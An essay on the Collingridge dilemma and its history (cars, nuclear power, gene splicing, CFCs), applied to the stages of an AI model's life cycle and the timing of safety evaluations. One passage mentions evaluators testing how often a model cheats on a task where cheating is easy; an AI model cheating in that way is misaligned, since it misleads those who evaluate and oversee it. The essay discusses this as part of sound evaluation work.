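# The Collingridge dilemma and AI: why safety knowledge comes late, and when to test

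## The dilemma, and the stages at which an AI model can be tested

The Collingridge dilemma is that people can easily change a technology while it is young, but they do not yet know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made this argument in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and people who assess new technologies have disputed it ever since. Timing is a practical question for artificial intelligence because a company builds an AI model in stages, and what it can learn about the model and what it can still change differ from stage to stage.

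### The motor car in 1908

Collingridge's own example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 people could easily have changed the car's design or the way drivers used it, but they had no way to predict air pollution, lead in petrol, the depletion of a non-renewable fuel, or the car's effects on social life. Later generations could measure all of these but found the car very hard to change. Refiners began adding lead to petrol only in the 1920s, so an observer in 1908 would have had to foresee a product that nobody had yet thought of making.

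Hansard (1908), the official report of the British Parliament, records what people did know that year. In July, the House of Lords debated the dust that cars threw over country villages. Lord Willoughby, who opened the debate, had counted 932 motor accidents and 215 deaths in the newspapers of 1907, and cited a market gardener whose produce the dust had ruined. Lord Montagu of Beaulieu, a keen motorist, answered that the country had roughly 60,000 cars and 40,000 motor cycles, that drivers were growing more considerate, and that "any really drastic legislation" would hurt many workers and a great deal of capital.

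The peers of 1908 already worried about harms from cars, especially dust, but their concerns were a poor guide to the harms that mattered fifty years later. The car was also somewhat harder to control than Collingridge's example implies. Montagu was already citing jobs and investment to defend an industry with 60,000 vehicles on the road, and Willoughby admitted that the police could not enforce the speed limit of twenty miles an hour. Control was still easier in 1908 than it later became, which is enough for the example to hold.

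### The information problem and the control problem

Collingridge reasoned that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know that the harms exist or are coming and are able to change the technology. He argued that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early in a technology's life, he wrote, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify intervening. Once the consequences are clear, "control has become costly and slow". The early difficulty is called the information problem, and the later one is called the control problem.

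Collingridge called this a dilemma but never set it out as one, so Croy did. In his version, anyone who wants to control a technology either predicts its effects early or reacts to them as they appear. Prediction fails because it is unreliable, and reaction fails because the technology has become rigid by then, so control fails. This conclusion is stronger than Collingridge's own, which was that control is "difficult, and not rarely impossible". Collingridge's version allows that people can control some technologies, and it is the one worth testing against cases.

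Collingridge worked in the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston in Birmingham and did research from the late 1970s to the early 1990s. He also supervised a thesis there on ways of taking lead out of petrol (McEvoy, 1979). Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe his larger aim as political. He wanted to give more influence over technological decisions to the people usually left out of them, and less to established interests. In his 1980 book, he asks whether people can control their technology at all. He expected forecasts to fail, so he looked for ways of deciding that would still work when they did, rather than for a better method of forecasting. He drew mainly on nuclear power, air and water pollution, and the history of the car, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the dilemma in practice.

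### How a technology becomes entrenched

A technology becomes hard to change as it becomes entrenched. Other technologies, investments, habits and interests come to depend on it, so changing it means changing them as well.

For the car, the process began with the roads. Willoughby complained that motorists were putting a new kind of traffic on roads unfit to carry it, and he wanted cars to slow down. Montagu preferred to change the roads, and reported that villages in Hampshire had already laid dustless paving with public and private money. The paving was a sensible answer to dust, but it was also an investment that suited the car, and each mile of it removed dust as an objection to driving faster.

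Other industries then adapt to the technology. Refineries produce the fuel that the engines burn, filling stations stock it, and engine makers design for what the stations sell. Changing the fuel now means changing the engines, pumps and refineries too. Meanwhile, the alternatives decline. *Locked into the car* (2018), from the Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA), attributes the petrol car's success over steam and electric rivals to interchangeable components, mass production, low prices and clever marketing. It also describes social norms that both shaped the car industry and were shaped by it, including where people lived and how much land they gave to vehicles. A family that has moved to a house reachable only by car would need more than a better bus service to give up the car.

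Much of this equipment lasts for decades. Seto (2016) writes about carbon lock-in, the same process in energy systems that burn fossil fuels, and emphasizes large capital costs, the long life of infrastructure and the ties between technical and economic systems. An owner who has paid for a plant that will run for forty years loses money if the rules change in year ten.

That owner will resist, and usually has the advantage. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread thinly over everyone. European biofuels policy shows how fast such interests can grow. According to Asveld (2016), in *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, a 2003 European directive made it compulsory to blend biofuels into ordinary fuel, in the hope of cutting emissions. Evidence then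 grew that crops raised for fuel push food farming onto newly cleared land, which releases carbon and can cancel the benefit. The European Commission proposed to cap fuels from food crops at 5% of transport energy. Producers replied that tighter rules would be unfair to those who had already invested, and several member states took their side. The Commission raised the cap to 7% and left the land clearance out of its carbon accounts. The proposed cap came only about eleven years after the first directive, and Asveld argues that biofuels would never have developed as far as they did without Europe's own policies.

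Forecasts can add to entrenchment too. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in energy planning, in which planners who fear a shortage assume generous growth in demand and build power stations to match. Consumers then use more because supply is plentiful, which makes the forecast seem correct. Entrenchment can also distort what people know. Genus and Stirling cite the case of Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings set a safe exposure limit that later proved wrong. When a few experts dominate a field and one side provides most of the funding for expertise, the information problem can last beyond the early years in which Collingridge placed it.

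### Deciding under ignorance

Collingridge distinguishes risk from ignorance to explain why we can't simply estimate the odds of harm early on and act on the estimate.

A person who decides under risk can list the possible outcomes and give each a probability. If a choice may lead to outcomes with values v₁, v₂, … vₙ and probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ that add up to one, its expected value is p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ. The person calculates this for each choice and takes the one with the highest expected value. Montagu began such a calculation in the Lords. He supposed that 100,000 cars and motor cycles each ran 100 miles a week, or about 520 million miles a year, and compared this with about 1,000 accidents, which gives roughly one accident for every half a million miles. The inputs were rough guesses, but a critic could improve them, and a minister could weigh the result against the benefits of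 motoring.

In 1908, nobody could have included leaded petrol in a sum of this kind, because nobody had thought of it as a possible outcome. When the list of possible outcomes is incomplete, the missing ones can't be given a probability or a value, and the probabilities of the listed ones add up to less than one by an unknown amount. Choosing in this situation is called deciding under ignorance. Many real decisions fall between these two cases. A textbook chapter, *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics*, uses the word "uncertainty" only for cases where people know what might happen but not how likely it is.

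Collingridge took his view of knowledge from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory can never be proved true, only tested in ways that might show it is false. Collingridge (1979) applied this to decisions in his doctoral thesis, *The fallibilist theory of value and its application to decision making*. He argued that no decision is ever justified once and for all, because later events may show it was a mistake. He therefore distrusted Bayesian decision methods, which assign probabilities to everything in doubt, because they give a single figure even when part of the answer is unknown. If any decision may prove wrong, then being easy to reverse is a reason to prefer one decision over another.

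### Corrigibility

Collingridge called this quality corrigibility, meaning how quickly and cheaply people can discover and correct a mistaken decision. He applied the term to decisions and to the technologies that result from them. AI researchers use the same word for an AI system's disposition to let people correct it or switch it off. Corrigibility in Collingridge's sense has three components.

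The cost of monitoring is the expense of finding out whether a decision was a mistake. Collingridge wanted monitoring to be a continuing "scrutiny of a decision's real consequences with the aim of finding error", which is broader than checking whether a technology works as intended. The cost of the error is the damage the mistake does before anyone corrects it. The time to correct it runs from noticing the mistake to eliminating it. Collingridge also wrote of a "control cost", the expense of applying the remedy. Where nobody can know that cost beforehand, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because an owner who has invested less money has less to lose by changing course.

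Willoughby's proposed limit of ten miles an hour in villages does well on this measure. A constable can watch the traffic, a wrong limit mostly wastes time, and Parliament can change it. A national network of trunk roads is much harder to correct, because its effects on towns take decades to appear and nobody can cheaply move a road. Collingridge found the same faults in nuclear power stations, large irrigation schemes, prefabricated tower blocks and the American space shuttle, which all took a long time to build, came in large units, and needed a lot of capital and special infrastructure. He conceded that flexibility is usually expensive, and Croy objects that nobody can estimate its cost early in a technology's life.

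Collingridge wanted continual adjustment. The government's spokesman in 1908 instead hoped that delay would bring agreement, so that a new motoring law would be "permanent and not have to be tinkered with continually".

### The life of an AI model

Liebert and Schmidt (2010) remark in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* that Collingridge was not very specific about what counts as early and what counts as late. For an AI model, the stages are fairly distinct.

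The kind of AI model behind a chatbot is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, that a program uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers a little at a time, using an enormous quantity of text and other material, so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Because developers don't write the numbers themselves, they have to test the model to find out what it can do, whereas with a program they had written line by line, they might find out by reading the code.

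A safety evaluation judges an AI system's risks through empirical tests of what the system can do, tends to do, or causes in use. To test what a model can do, an evaluator might set it hacking exercises on a sealed network and count how many it solves. To test what it tends to do, the evaluator might give it a task on which cheating is easy and record how often it cheats. To find out what it causes in use, the evaluator has to study the people who use it, for instance to see whether they come to rely on it for decisions they once made themselves. Solving an exercise shows that the model has the ability, but failing is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because a better prompt or better tools might have led it to succeed.

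The stages from first plan to withdrawal make up the model life cycle. The costs below are rough estimates for a large commercial model.

| Stage | What the developer can still change | Rough cost of a change | What the developer can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Size, purpose, whether to build it | Staff time, plus any computing already under contract | Forecasts from earlier and smaller models |
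| Choice of data | What the model will learn from | Filtering and small trial runs | Contents of the data; their effect on small models |
| Training | Data still to come; whether to continue | From a few days' computing to the whole run | Abilities of an unfinished model |
| Fine-tuning | Manner, refusals, use of tools | Days or weeks of work | Abilities and tendencies of a nearly finished model |
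| Internal deployment | Permissions, monitoring, further fine-tuning | Interrupted work, a later release | Behaviour on real tasks, among few users |
| Release | Date, terms and form of access | Lost revenue, lost ground to rivals | Little that is new; a decision on the results so far |
| Use by the public | Safeguards and updates, if the company runs the model | Disruption for users and dependent businesses | Misuse, rare faults, slow effects on people |
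| Withdrawal | When and how to switch it off | Customers must move to something else | A full record of use, for the next model |

At the planning stage the model does not exist, so developers can test only its predecessors. They can forecast how well the model will predict text on average, because this improves fairly smoothly with more computing and data. It is harder to forecast whether the model will have a particular ability, such as finding unknown flaws in software. At the stage of choosing training data, developers can inspect the data, but there is far too much for people to read, so they sort it with automatic filters. They also train small models on different mixtures of data to see how the mixture affects the model.

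Developers spend most of a model's budget at once, during training. A large run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer saves copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints, and can test one while the run continues or return to it if something goes wrong. Going back a few days is a minor setback, but a developer who discovers near the end that the data should have been different from the start may have to pay for the run again. Checkpoints are also awkward to test because they have learned to continue text, not to follow instructions, so an evaluator has to work to draw out abilities that the finished model would show immediately.

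During fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a much smaller set of examples and feedback to make it helpful, shape its manner, and teach it to refuse certain requests. The developer can repeat this many times. Fine-tuning changes a model's behavior more easily than its knowledge, so a model that has learned to refuse a dangerous question may still have the answer in its weights. Because a model's tendencies depend heavily on fine-tuning, evaluators learn little about them by testing a checkpoint from before fine-tuning.

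Then the company's own staff often start to use the model to write software or run experiments. This stage, called internal deployment, is the first time the model does real work, on long and untidy tasks that no evaluator designed. Its mistakes can now have real consequences. Up to this point, the public and the government generally know only what the company chooses to tell them. Liebert and Schmidt argue that in the original form of the dilemma, the controller is someone outside the technology, such as a politician. But early in an AI model's life, the people best placed to know about a harm and the people able to prevent it mostly work for the same firm.

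A company can release a model in two ways, and the choice largely determines how much control it has afterwards. If it keeps the weights on its own computers and lets customers send questions to the model, it can add a filter, replace the model or close an account the same day. If it publishes the weights, anyone can download, run and modify them, and the company cannot control those copies.

Some things about a model can be learned only once the public uses it. Millions of people try things that a few hundred testers did not think of, and some effects on users' habits or work take months to build up. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) calls a technology experimental while people have little experience of operating it. It regards introducing such a technology as an experiment on society, because surprises remain likely even after every reasonable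 effort to anticipate them. During the months when these effects are building up, businesses build the model into their products and users get used to how it behaves.

Withdrawal, the last stage, is technically simple for a model that runs only on the company's computers. The company stops the service and usually offers its customers a newer model, trained in part on what the company learned from the old one. AI models in general can therefore become entrenched even if a particular model does not. A model may be in service for a year or two and leave few people attached to it, but the firms and offices that have reorganised their work around AI models still need one.

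## Nuclear power, gene splicing and CFCs: which earlier technologies could still be steered

Collingridge treated the dilemma as a starting point, and his remedy was to seek corrigible decisions, ones that can be corrected later, instead of better forecasts. Whether this works depends partly on what people must give up to keep decisions corrigible, and critics have challenged him on that point. The historical evidence is also mixed. People have run some poorly understood technologies quite safely, but have taken decades to act on some harms that scientists had already explained.

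### Decisions that people can correct

Genus and Stirling list seven ways of keeping a technology under control, drawn from Collingridge's books. The seven, which Collingridge regarded as equivalent, are keeping options open, choosing technologies that tolerate error, escaping the hedging circle, making systems easier to control, managing entrenchment, making experts less dogmatic, and avoiding excessive scale.

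Keeping options open means developing several technologies for the same purpose, so that nobody depends on any one of them. A country that gets its electricity from coal, gas and dams can give up coal more easily than a country that has only coal. A technology tolerates error when people can find and fix a wrong choice quickly and the wrong choice costs little more than the right one would have. Bus routes tolerate error better than tunnels, for example, because a city can move buses to a different route within a week but can't move a tunnel.

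Low fixed costs, small units and short lead times together let a planner adjust to demand, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a planner expects demand for electricity to rise by 1,000 megawatts over ten years. One large power station would meet it for £1,000 million, but takes ten years to build, so the planner has to order it now. Small stations of 100 megawatts cost £120 million each and take two years, so the planner can order each one shortly before it is needed. If demand rises as expected, ten small stations cost £200 million more than the large one. If growth stops at 300 megawatts, the planner builds only three, for £360 million, and saves £640 million. If p is the chance that growth stops early, the small stations are cheaper on average when 640p is greater than 200(1 − p), that is, when p is above about 0.24.

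With small stations, the planner also needs to know less. The planner must forecast ten years ahead to order the large station but only two years ahead to order small ones, and can revise the forecast before each order. Collingridge hoped to solve the information problem this way. In exchange, the planner pays the £200 million whenever the original forecast was right.

### The hedging circle

Energy planners in Collingridge's time generally built large. He blamed the hedging circle, in which forecasts of demand fulfil themselves.

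The planner in the example worries more about building too little capacity than too much, because a shortage brings blackouts and public blame, while a surplus raises bills somewhat and few people will trace the increase to its cause. So the planner raises the forecast, and a high forecast favours the large station. Once the station is running, its owner has electricity to sell, customers install electric heating, and demand climbs to the 1,000 megawatts. Anyone who checks the record afterwards will find that the forecast was accurate, put p close to zero, and conclude that small stations or a programme to insulate houses would have wasted money. The circle therefore distorts the one figure the planner needed to make the choice. Genus and Stirling note that this reasoning makes a centralised system seem to have a lower cost of error than decentralised supply or energy efficiency, and that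 later experience has exposed the fallacy.

Fisheries show a similar bias. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes work by Donald Ludwig, Ray Hilborn and Carl Walters (1993) on natural resources whose sustainable yield nobody knows exactly. Political pressure pushes officials towards the most optimistic estimates, because a higher estimate permits a larger catch, and so fleets overfish even where laws exist to prevent it. In these cases somebody has to choose a number before the right one is known, and the people who want to build or fish have more influence over the choice.

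Collingridge named three further obstacles to correcting mistakes: competition, dogmatic experts and scale. He thought competition often reduced the number of options. When rival firms or countries all believe that one technology is the future, they compete to improve it, stop exploring alternatives and seldom question whether they chose well. He thought experts made matters worse when large organisations paid for their work, because they tended to be too optimistic and too narrowly technical, and because official secrecy kept others from checking them. He expected experts to disagree and saw nothing wrong with a scientist arguing for a policy, so he wanted institutions that could make use of the disagreement, not neutral experts.

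Large scale lowers the cost of each unit once a plant is running, but it also makes the owner slower to respond and changing course more expensive. Collingridge took his alternative from the American political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that governments do better by making small changes to the way things are, while the people affected push back and adjust to one another. Collingridge turned this into a strict rule that people should avoid any decision they cannot take in small steps.

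Collingridge's rule may be too strict. Liebert and Schmidt comment in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* that people who took his criteria seriously might stop developing new technologies altogether. Genus and Stirling, who are more sympathetic, concede that climate change seems to call for fast, sweeping transformation. They answer that small steps can add up to radical change, but admit that the tension remains.

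### Croy's objection

Croy's 1996 article is the most thorough attack on the remedy. His formal version of the dilemma is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject a premise. Collingridge thought that most researchers had tried to refute the premise that early prediction fails, and that they were bound to fail. Croy instead rejects the premise that a technology is either at an early stage, when nobody knows what to change, or at a late stage, when change is expensive, difficult and slow. Knowledge comes by degrees, and many technologies, perhaps most, are at a stage where people can already predict some effects and still make some changes. An electric car in 1990 was a new product, yet an engineer could forecast its effects far better than anyone could have forecast those of the petrol car in 1908. Collingridge also gave no test for when a technology counts as new, so a reader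 can't tell when his advice applies.

People can change a technology during the period, if there is one, after they know enough to justify the change and before it becomes too expensive for them to accept. The either/or premise that Croy criticizes leaves no room for such a period, and Croy is right that one often exists. But Croy's argument does not refute Collingridge's own, weaker conclusion, which amounts to saying that the knowledge usually arrives too late. Croy's argument turns the dilemma from a point of logic into a question about timing, which people have to answer separately for each technology. Better testing would provide the knowledge earlier, and corrigible design would delay the point at which change becomes too expensive.

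Croy also argues that developers cannot tell early on how much to spend on corrigibility. Easily corrected systems usually cost more, as Collingridge admitted, so a developer has to decide what share of the budget should go to detecting and correcting errors. That depends on what monitoring will cost, how much damage the errors will do and how long they will take to put right. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody expected the pollution or had the means of measuring it. Corrigibility would be most useful in the early period, when its cost is hardest to know. Collingridge says that reliable prediction is impossible at that stage, so Croy concludes that Collingridge's principle has no practical use.

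Croy argues that flexibility and control both depend on prediction. Collingridge advised people to keep as many options open as they could, but every decision closes some options and opens others, and the number that remain is practically infinite. People therefore have to predict which options will be worth having. Collingridge also preferred systems that respond quickly to mistakes, because he thought mistakes were certain to occur. Croy replies that they may be rare or trivial, in which case the money spent on responding to them is wasted. He adds that people might reasonably accept a less flexible approach when speed matters more, as in the race to the moon, the search for a cure for AIDS and the rush to be first in a market.

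Croy still gives corrigibility a role in his own proposal, which varies with how much people know. When they know nothing, they have no reason to prefer any path and may as well choose at random. When they know a little, they should develop varied alternatives, including some that are easy to correct. As their predictions improve, they can concentrate on the paths that look best.

### Tutoring software in the 1990s

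Croy applied all this to an early form of artificial intelligence, software that taught students individually. Hopes were high. In 1979 the philosopher Patrick Suppes predicted that by 2020 or soon after, a computer tutor would hold the kind of close dialogue with a student that Socrates had wanted. Researchers had also found that the average student with their own tutor scored two standard deviations above the average student in a class of thirty, which would put the tutored student above roughly 98% of the class. If tutoring followed rules, programmers could write them down and give every student a tutor.

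Developers could build expert systems or decision support systems. An expert system makes a decision that a human expert used to make. Croy mentions one from 1989 that eventually replaced graduate assistants in evaluating students' work. A decision support system gives the teacher information and analysis but leaves the decision to them. Croy judged decision support more corrigible because students and classrooms vary unpredictably, and a teacher can adapt to a new situation, sometimes after seeing a single case. The strengths of automated teaching were endless repetition and the ability to reach almost any number of students.

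He did not think schools should reject expert systems, but he wanted developers to pursue decision support just as vigorously, go slowly, and start monitoring early. They would need to monitor test scores and also the software's effects on cooperation, privacy, equal opportunity and concern for individual students. Nobody could predict those effects, but decades of educational television, radio and programmed texts had shown which values were likely to suffer, so schools could know what to watch for.

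Croy preferred the teacher on the explicit condition that computers did not yet match people in judgement and in learning from experience. That is much less true now than it was in 1996, but part of his argument would still hold even if it were completely false. A teacher who still reads the students' work can notice that the software is marking it badly. If a school has handed over the marking and let its markers go, it has to discover the fault some other way and then hire people to replace the software.

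### A reply for Collingridge

Collingridge gave part of an answer in *Critical Decision Making* (1982). In a passage that Croy quotes, he argued that a person can judge a system's flexibility from the system alone, without knowing how it will interact with its surroundings. An engineer can read a power station's lead time, unit size and capital cost from the plans. If two designs supply the same electricity at the same price, but one takes two years to build and the other takes ten, the engineer has a reason to prefer the quicker one without guessing what will go wrong.

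That settles the choice only when the flexible option costs no more. In the power station example it costs £200 million more, so the planner has to know whether p is above 0.24, which the plans can't show. Collingridge could look for the answer in the history of similar decisions. Genus and Stirling stress that he wanted people to learn from whole classes of past decisions, because he thought they could know how a kind of decision tends to fail while knowing little about the technology at hand. If a third of earlier ten-year forecasts had turned out badly wrong, that would justify paying for the small stations, even with no hint of why the next forecast might fail.

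This is still a kind of prediction, so Croy is right that Collingridge can't do without prediction altogether. But a rate of error is much easier to estimate than a list of harms. A planner in 1908 could have found out how often earlier inventions had caused serious unexpected harm without ever thinking of lead in petrol. The reply is weakest for a technology with no close precedents, because there are no past decisions to count, and for one caught in a hedging circle, where errors don't show up in the record. It also gives no answer when delay itself does serious harm, as in Croy's example of the search for a cure for AIDS. Anyone who proposes the slower, more correctable path in such a case has to count the people who will die in the meantime.

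### Risks that people managed well

Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked how far the dilemma had prevented people from controlling technology. His article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, is part of a collection on the law of the near future, listed in the UCLA Law Review's *TagPULSE Symposium 2016* (2016). Its remarks on artificial intelligence are about ten years old.

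Parson separates the conditions for knowledge from the conditions for control. Knowledge means understanding what causes a harm and what would reduce it. Control means having the technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support to act. Collingridge described the two as moving in opposite directions over time. Parson finds that both also vary widely between technologies, and that strength in one can make up for weakness in the other.

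Most of the successes Parson counts over the forty years before 2016 involved familiar mechanisms of harm. A factory may use a wholly new process, but if it emits sulphur dioxide, chemists already know the effects and regulators already have tools for limiting them. Regulation still lags behind, because industries resist it and often defeat the first attempt or two. As the number of cars or factories grows, however, the harm becomes harder to deny, and engineers find cheaper ways of reducing it. The United States, for example, had millions of polluting cars on the road before it cut their emissions. Parson admits that this counts as success only if the environment can recover from the damage done in the meantime.

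Aviation and nuclear power succeeded for a different reason. Nobody can fully calculate how a reactor or an air traffic system might fail, and serious accidents are too rare for most operators to experience one. But engineers can add several independent layers of protection, so that one failure does not lead to the next. A fairly small number of competent organisations run the equipment and share what they learn from minor faults. Hardly anyone argues against strict safety in principle, because the disaster is easy to picture. Parson calls this embedded precaution. It can be wasteful, because engineers who don't know exactly where the danger lies have to guard against more than necessary.

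Parson supports his claim about nuclear power with death tolls. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. He puts the public's projected radiation deaths from Fukushima in 2011 at close to zero too, though he attributes roughly fifty deaths among ill and elderly people to the evacuation. Chernobyl in 1986 killed about 35 people soon after the accident and is projected to kill 4,000 more through cancer. Pollution from American coal plants killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. Parson concludes that the United States could have replaced its coal plants with Soviet reactors, suffered up to three Chernobyls a year, and still saved lives.

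This comparison is sensitive to the estimated death toll. Three such disasters would kill about 12,100 people, only slightly fewer than coal did. An earlier United Nations estimate put Chernobyl's toll at 10,000 deaths, and at that toll even two disasters a year would be worse than coal. The narrower claim that reactors have killed far fewer people than their critics feared in the 1970s does not depend on this comparison. Parson does not count the long-term storage of waste or the diversion of nuclear material into weapons as part of the success.

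Nuclear power is listed among the successes even though it was also Collingridge's leading example of the dilemma, because Parson and Collingridge were measuring different things. Parson mostly counts deaths, while Collingridge asked whether a country that had made a mistake could undo it. A reactor can run safely for forty years and still be a bad investment that its owners cannot reverse. Embedded precaution may even make the investment harder to reverse, since extra layers of protection add to the capital cost and construction time.

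### Gene splicing, and the question of luck

The remaining successes Parson identifies arose in scientific research, and all involved the possibility of extreme catastrophe. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA, and some feared that a modified organism might escape and spread. Decades later virologists tried to make dangerous influenza strains pass between mammals, in work called gain-of-function research. Physicists had to consider whether collisions in new particle accelerators, at Brookhaven on Long Island and at CERN near Geneva, might set off a process that would destroy the Earth.

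Knowledge was very poor in all these cases. Experts disagreed about whether the dangers were real, and comparisons with familiar processes gave only weak upper limits on the odds of harm. But control was unusually strong. Public agencies paid for much of the work, reviewed proposals and could attach conditions. The researchers were few and knew one another, which helped keep the debate informed. Biologists halted the DNA experiments while they assessed the risk, then resumed under stricter laboratory rules. The accelerators needed no formal halt, because they were still under construction during the debate. When Parson wrote, the American government had stopped funding the influenza experiments and had not finished assessing them.

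Nothing terrible followed from the DNA work or the accelerators, but Parson doubts whether this shows that the risks were managed well. If the experts really knew so little, their assessments may have been ceremonial, and the decision to go ahead may have turned out well only by luck.

Suppose the DNA work and the accelerators had each carried a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, which nobody would call acceptable. There would still have been an 81 percent chance that both ended safely, so two good outcomes are only weak evidence that the people in charge judged the risk correctly. And if a disaster had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be left to record it. The DNA case is still evidence of control, because it shows that worried scientists can stop, and can persuade others to stop, before they have proof of harm.

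The puzzle is older than Parson's article. Lowrance's *And Grappling With Its Risks* is a review of *Averting Catastrophe*, a 1986 book by Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse about technological close calls. Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger happened that same year, not long after the chemical disaster at Bhopal in India, so the book's readers had fresh reason to wonder how far they could trust a good safety record.

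### Risks that people managed badly

Nearly all the hardest environmental problems of the past half century involved a substance or activity that people had thought harmless until a scientist discovered how it did damage. In the 1950s Arie Haagen-Smit traced Los Angeles smog to reactions among exhaust gases in sunlight. In 1962 Rachel Carson drew public attention to pesticides that build up in animals' fat. In the 1990s Theo Colborn and her colleagues found that some of the same chemicals could also disturb hormones at much lower concentrations, a danger that regulators had no reason to look for when they dealt with the first one.

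Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are the best-known case. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators and spray cans because they are stable and not poisonous. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where each chlorine atom destroys many molecules of ozone. Ozone protects life on the ground from ultraviolet light. By then CFCs were already used on a large scale. Parson explains why such a discovery damages both knowledge and control. Scientists have honest doubts about a new mechanism, companies with money at stake add their own, and the public cannot easily separate the two. Governments may also have no law or agency that covers the new danger.

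Even so, governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, thirteen years after the discovery, and later phased them out. Progress on substitutes made it easier to argue that the limits were affordable. CFCs were also less entrenched than the petrol car, because manufacturers could change the gas in a refrigerator without asking customers to change how they lived. The case counts against the strict form of the dilemma, although people went on releasing CFCs during those thirteen years, and the chemicals stay in the atmosphere for decades.

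Climate change fits this pattern less well, as Parson points out. Scientists have known for more than a century that carbon dioxide traps heat, and two or three decades before governments took up the issue, they had confirmed that the effect could be important. He blames most of the later controversy on interests opposed to controls. Climate change remained hard to control long after lack of information had become a smaller problem.

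Some risks depend mainly on how people respond to a technology. A small example is the rebound effect: when cars use less fuel per mile, driving becomes cheaper, so people drive more, which cancels up to a third of the fuel saving. Larger examples include the effect of smartphones on safe driving and on teenagers' social lives, and the possibility that parents will compete to enhance their children's genes. Engineers cannot discover such effects by studying the device, because they depend on choices people have yet to make. These risks are also harder to control, because banning the device would remove its good uses along with the bad, while a rule about behaviour has to reach millions of people and may intrude on their liberty. Parson suggests drawing lessons from the history of gun control.

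The technologies in the last group have vague boundaries, though each has a single name that makes it look like one thing. Parson lists genetically modified organisms, synthetic biology, cloning, nanotechnology, climate engineering, "fracking" and artificial intelligence. People argue about the name, and supporters and opponents may have quite different activities in mind. A law that targets the name can cover harmless work and miss dangerous work, or researchers can avoid it by slightly changing their methods, as happened with clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research. Parson concedes that this group may be only an extreme version of the previous one, since people can use a loosely defined capability for almost anything.

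### Where artificial intelligence fits

Parson placed artificial intelligence in one of the six classes, but he was writing about the field as a whole. The large models described in the previous section have features of all six.

| Kind of risk | Feature of AI that resembles it | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar mechanism | Fraud, break-ins through known software flaws, power use by data centres | AI can make the harm cheaper to cause and more frequent |
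| Embedded precaution | A few companies train the largest models, on a few sites | Designs change within a year or two, and people disagree about the danger |
| Scientific research | A training run is an experiment by a small community of specialists | Private companies pay for most large runs and compete with one another |
| New mechanism | Tendencies that training produces without anyone's intending them | Developers can test for some of them before release |
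| Human response | Reliance on the model for advice, company or schoolwork | The company can change the model while people are using it |
| Vague boundaries | One word covers spam filters, chatbots and robots | A rule can name a narrower group of models |

Aviation became safe through decades of experience with standard designs and near-universal agreement that a crash is unacceptable. AI companies, by contrast, replace their models before anyone has ten years of experience with them. AI does resemble aviation and nuclear power in that a regulator could inspect a handful of companies, much as it inspects reactors, but the number of places to inspect is no longer small once a company publishes a model's weights.

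Before release, a model most resembles the research cases. Its developers know little about its risks but can still delay, retrain or abandon it. After release, use reveals effects that depend on how people respond, and developers lose control, slowly if the company runs the model itself and immediately if it publishes the weights. This is a good reason to test before release, but it also means that developers rely on early control, whose successes are the hardest to tell apart from luck. A series of releases without a disaster would be weak evidence that the tests were sound, for the same reason that two safe outcomes were weak evidence about gene splicing and particle accelerators. Developers would learn more from tests they expect to fail sometimes, and from near misses that they record and share, as airlines do.

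The term "AI" is vague, but people can partly avoid that problem by asking specific questions without it. "Does AI threaten jobs?" and "Can this model help someone attack a power grid?" need different evidence, and different people can act on the answers. The second question has a fairly definite test, while the first will stay open until employers have made their choices.

### Who decides

Parson expected the harder kinds of risk to become more common, and he proposed that governments act earlier and on weaker evidence. He wanted assessors to take disciplined speculation seriously and ask how people might want to use a new capability. He also wanted governments to be readier to restrict research itself and to impose controls that might prove stricter than necessary. His example was a gene-editing kit that hobbyists could buy for about $200. Once thousands of people have one at home, no agency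 can supervise them, so regulators must either act earlier or hope that no one does harm. Because such controls would rest on guesses, officials would need the power to loosen them as well as tighten them, which applies Collingridge's idea of corrigibility to the regulation instead of the technology.

Parson and Collingridge differ about who should hold the power. Parson would give more of it to technically competent bodies, though he acknowledges that this raises problems of accountability and democratic legitimacy. Collingridge distrusted experts who answered mainly to large organisations, and wanted the people affected to have a say.

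Genus and Stirling think later readers have overlooked this part of Collingridge's work, among others. They reviewed writing on "responsible innovation", a movement that asks scientists and companies to anticipate the effects of their work and consult the public early. The European Union made the idea part of its research funding programme, Horizon 2020. Writers in the field constantly cite the dilemma, but Genus and Stirling find that few engage with the rest of Collingridge's work. They typically take the information problem from him and conclude that innovators should look further ahead and consult more widely. Collingridge expected mistakes even with foresight, so he cared more about whether a project was open to criticism and reversible. He also wanted people to keep monitoring entrenched technologies, which responsible innovation addresses less because it focuses on emerging ones.

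Genus and Stirling argue that accountability suffered most. A company can consult the public about how to carry out a project it has already chosen, and call the result responsible, even though nobody outside the company could choose a different project. Collingridge considered the choice between projects the important one, so he opposed subsidies that favoured one technology over its rivals.

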